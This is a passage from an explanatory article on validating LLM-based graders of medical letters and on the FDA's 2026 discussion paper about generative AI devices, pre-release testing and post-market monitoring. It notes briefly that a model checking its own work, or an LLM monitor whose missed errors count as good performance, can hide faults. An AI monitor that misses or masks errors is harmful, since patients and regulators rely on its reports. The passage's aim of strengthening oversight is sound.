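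Doctors still have to grade a sample of the letters, including some on which the graders agree. Otherwise nobody knows whether the old grader raised false alarms or the new one misses real errors. The doctors' grades matter most when a model checks its own work, because replacing the underlying model changes the writer and the checker at once. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, recommends version tracking and periodic revalidation for graders, and suggests running a grader silently on real cases before it can affect care.

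### FDA's questions about generative devices

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) notes that the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices contains 26 questions for the public and is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA suggests assessing a device's competence before release with benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation, somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess trainee doctors.

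Part of the paper is about what happens after a change. According to the law firm Katten, monitoring may need to cover the supplier's underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own. FDA also asks about master files, which a supplier could use to give the agency confidential information about its model. These could help FDA check what had changed, but the manufacturer might still not see the details and would then have to test the new model without them.

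The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards (Crowell, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). The evidence FDA expects for monitoring and managing changes could depend on the device's risk. Covington (2026), another law firm, calls the framework a useful starting point that leaves many important questions open. FDA received more than 500 comments, which *GenAI*, a report from the regulatory professionals' society RAPS, describes as competing advice.

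No test before release can cover everything a generative device might write, which is a reason to rely more on monitoring. But monitoring finds errors only after they have reached patients, and if a language model does the monitoring, the errors it misses count as good performance. Relying more on monitoring and less on testing is also harder to justify for an update than for a first release. The manufacturer already has the fixed cases and the old version's letters, so it can use them to test the new version before any patient is affected.
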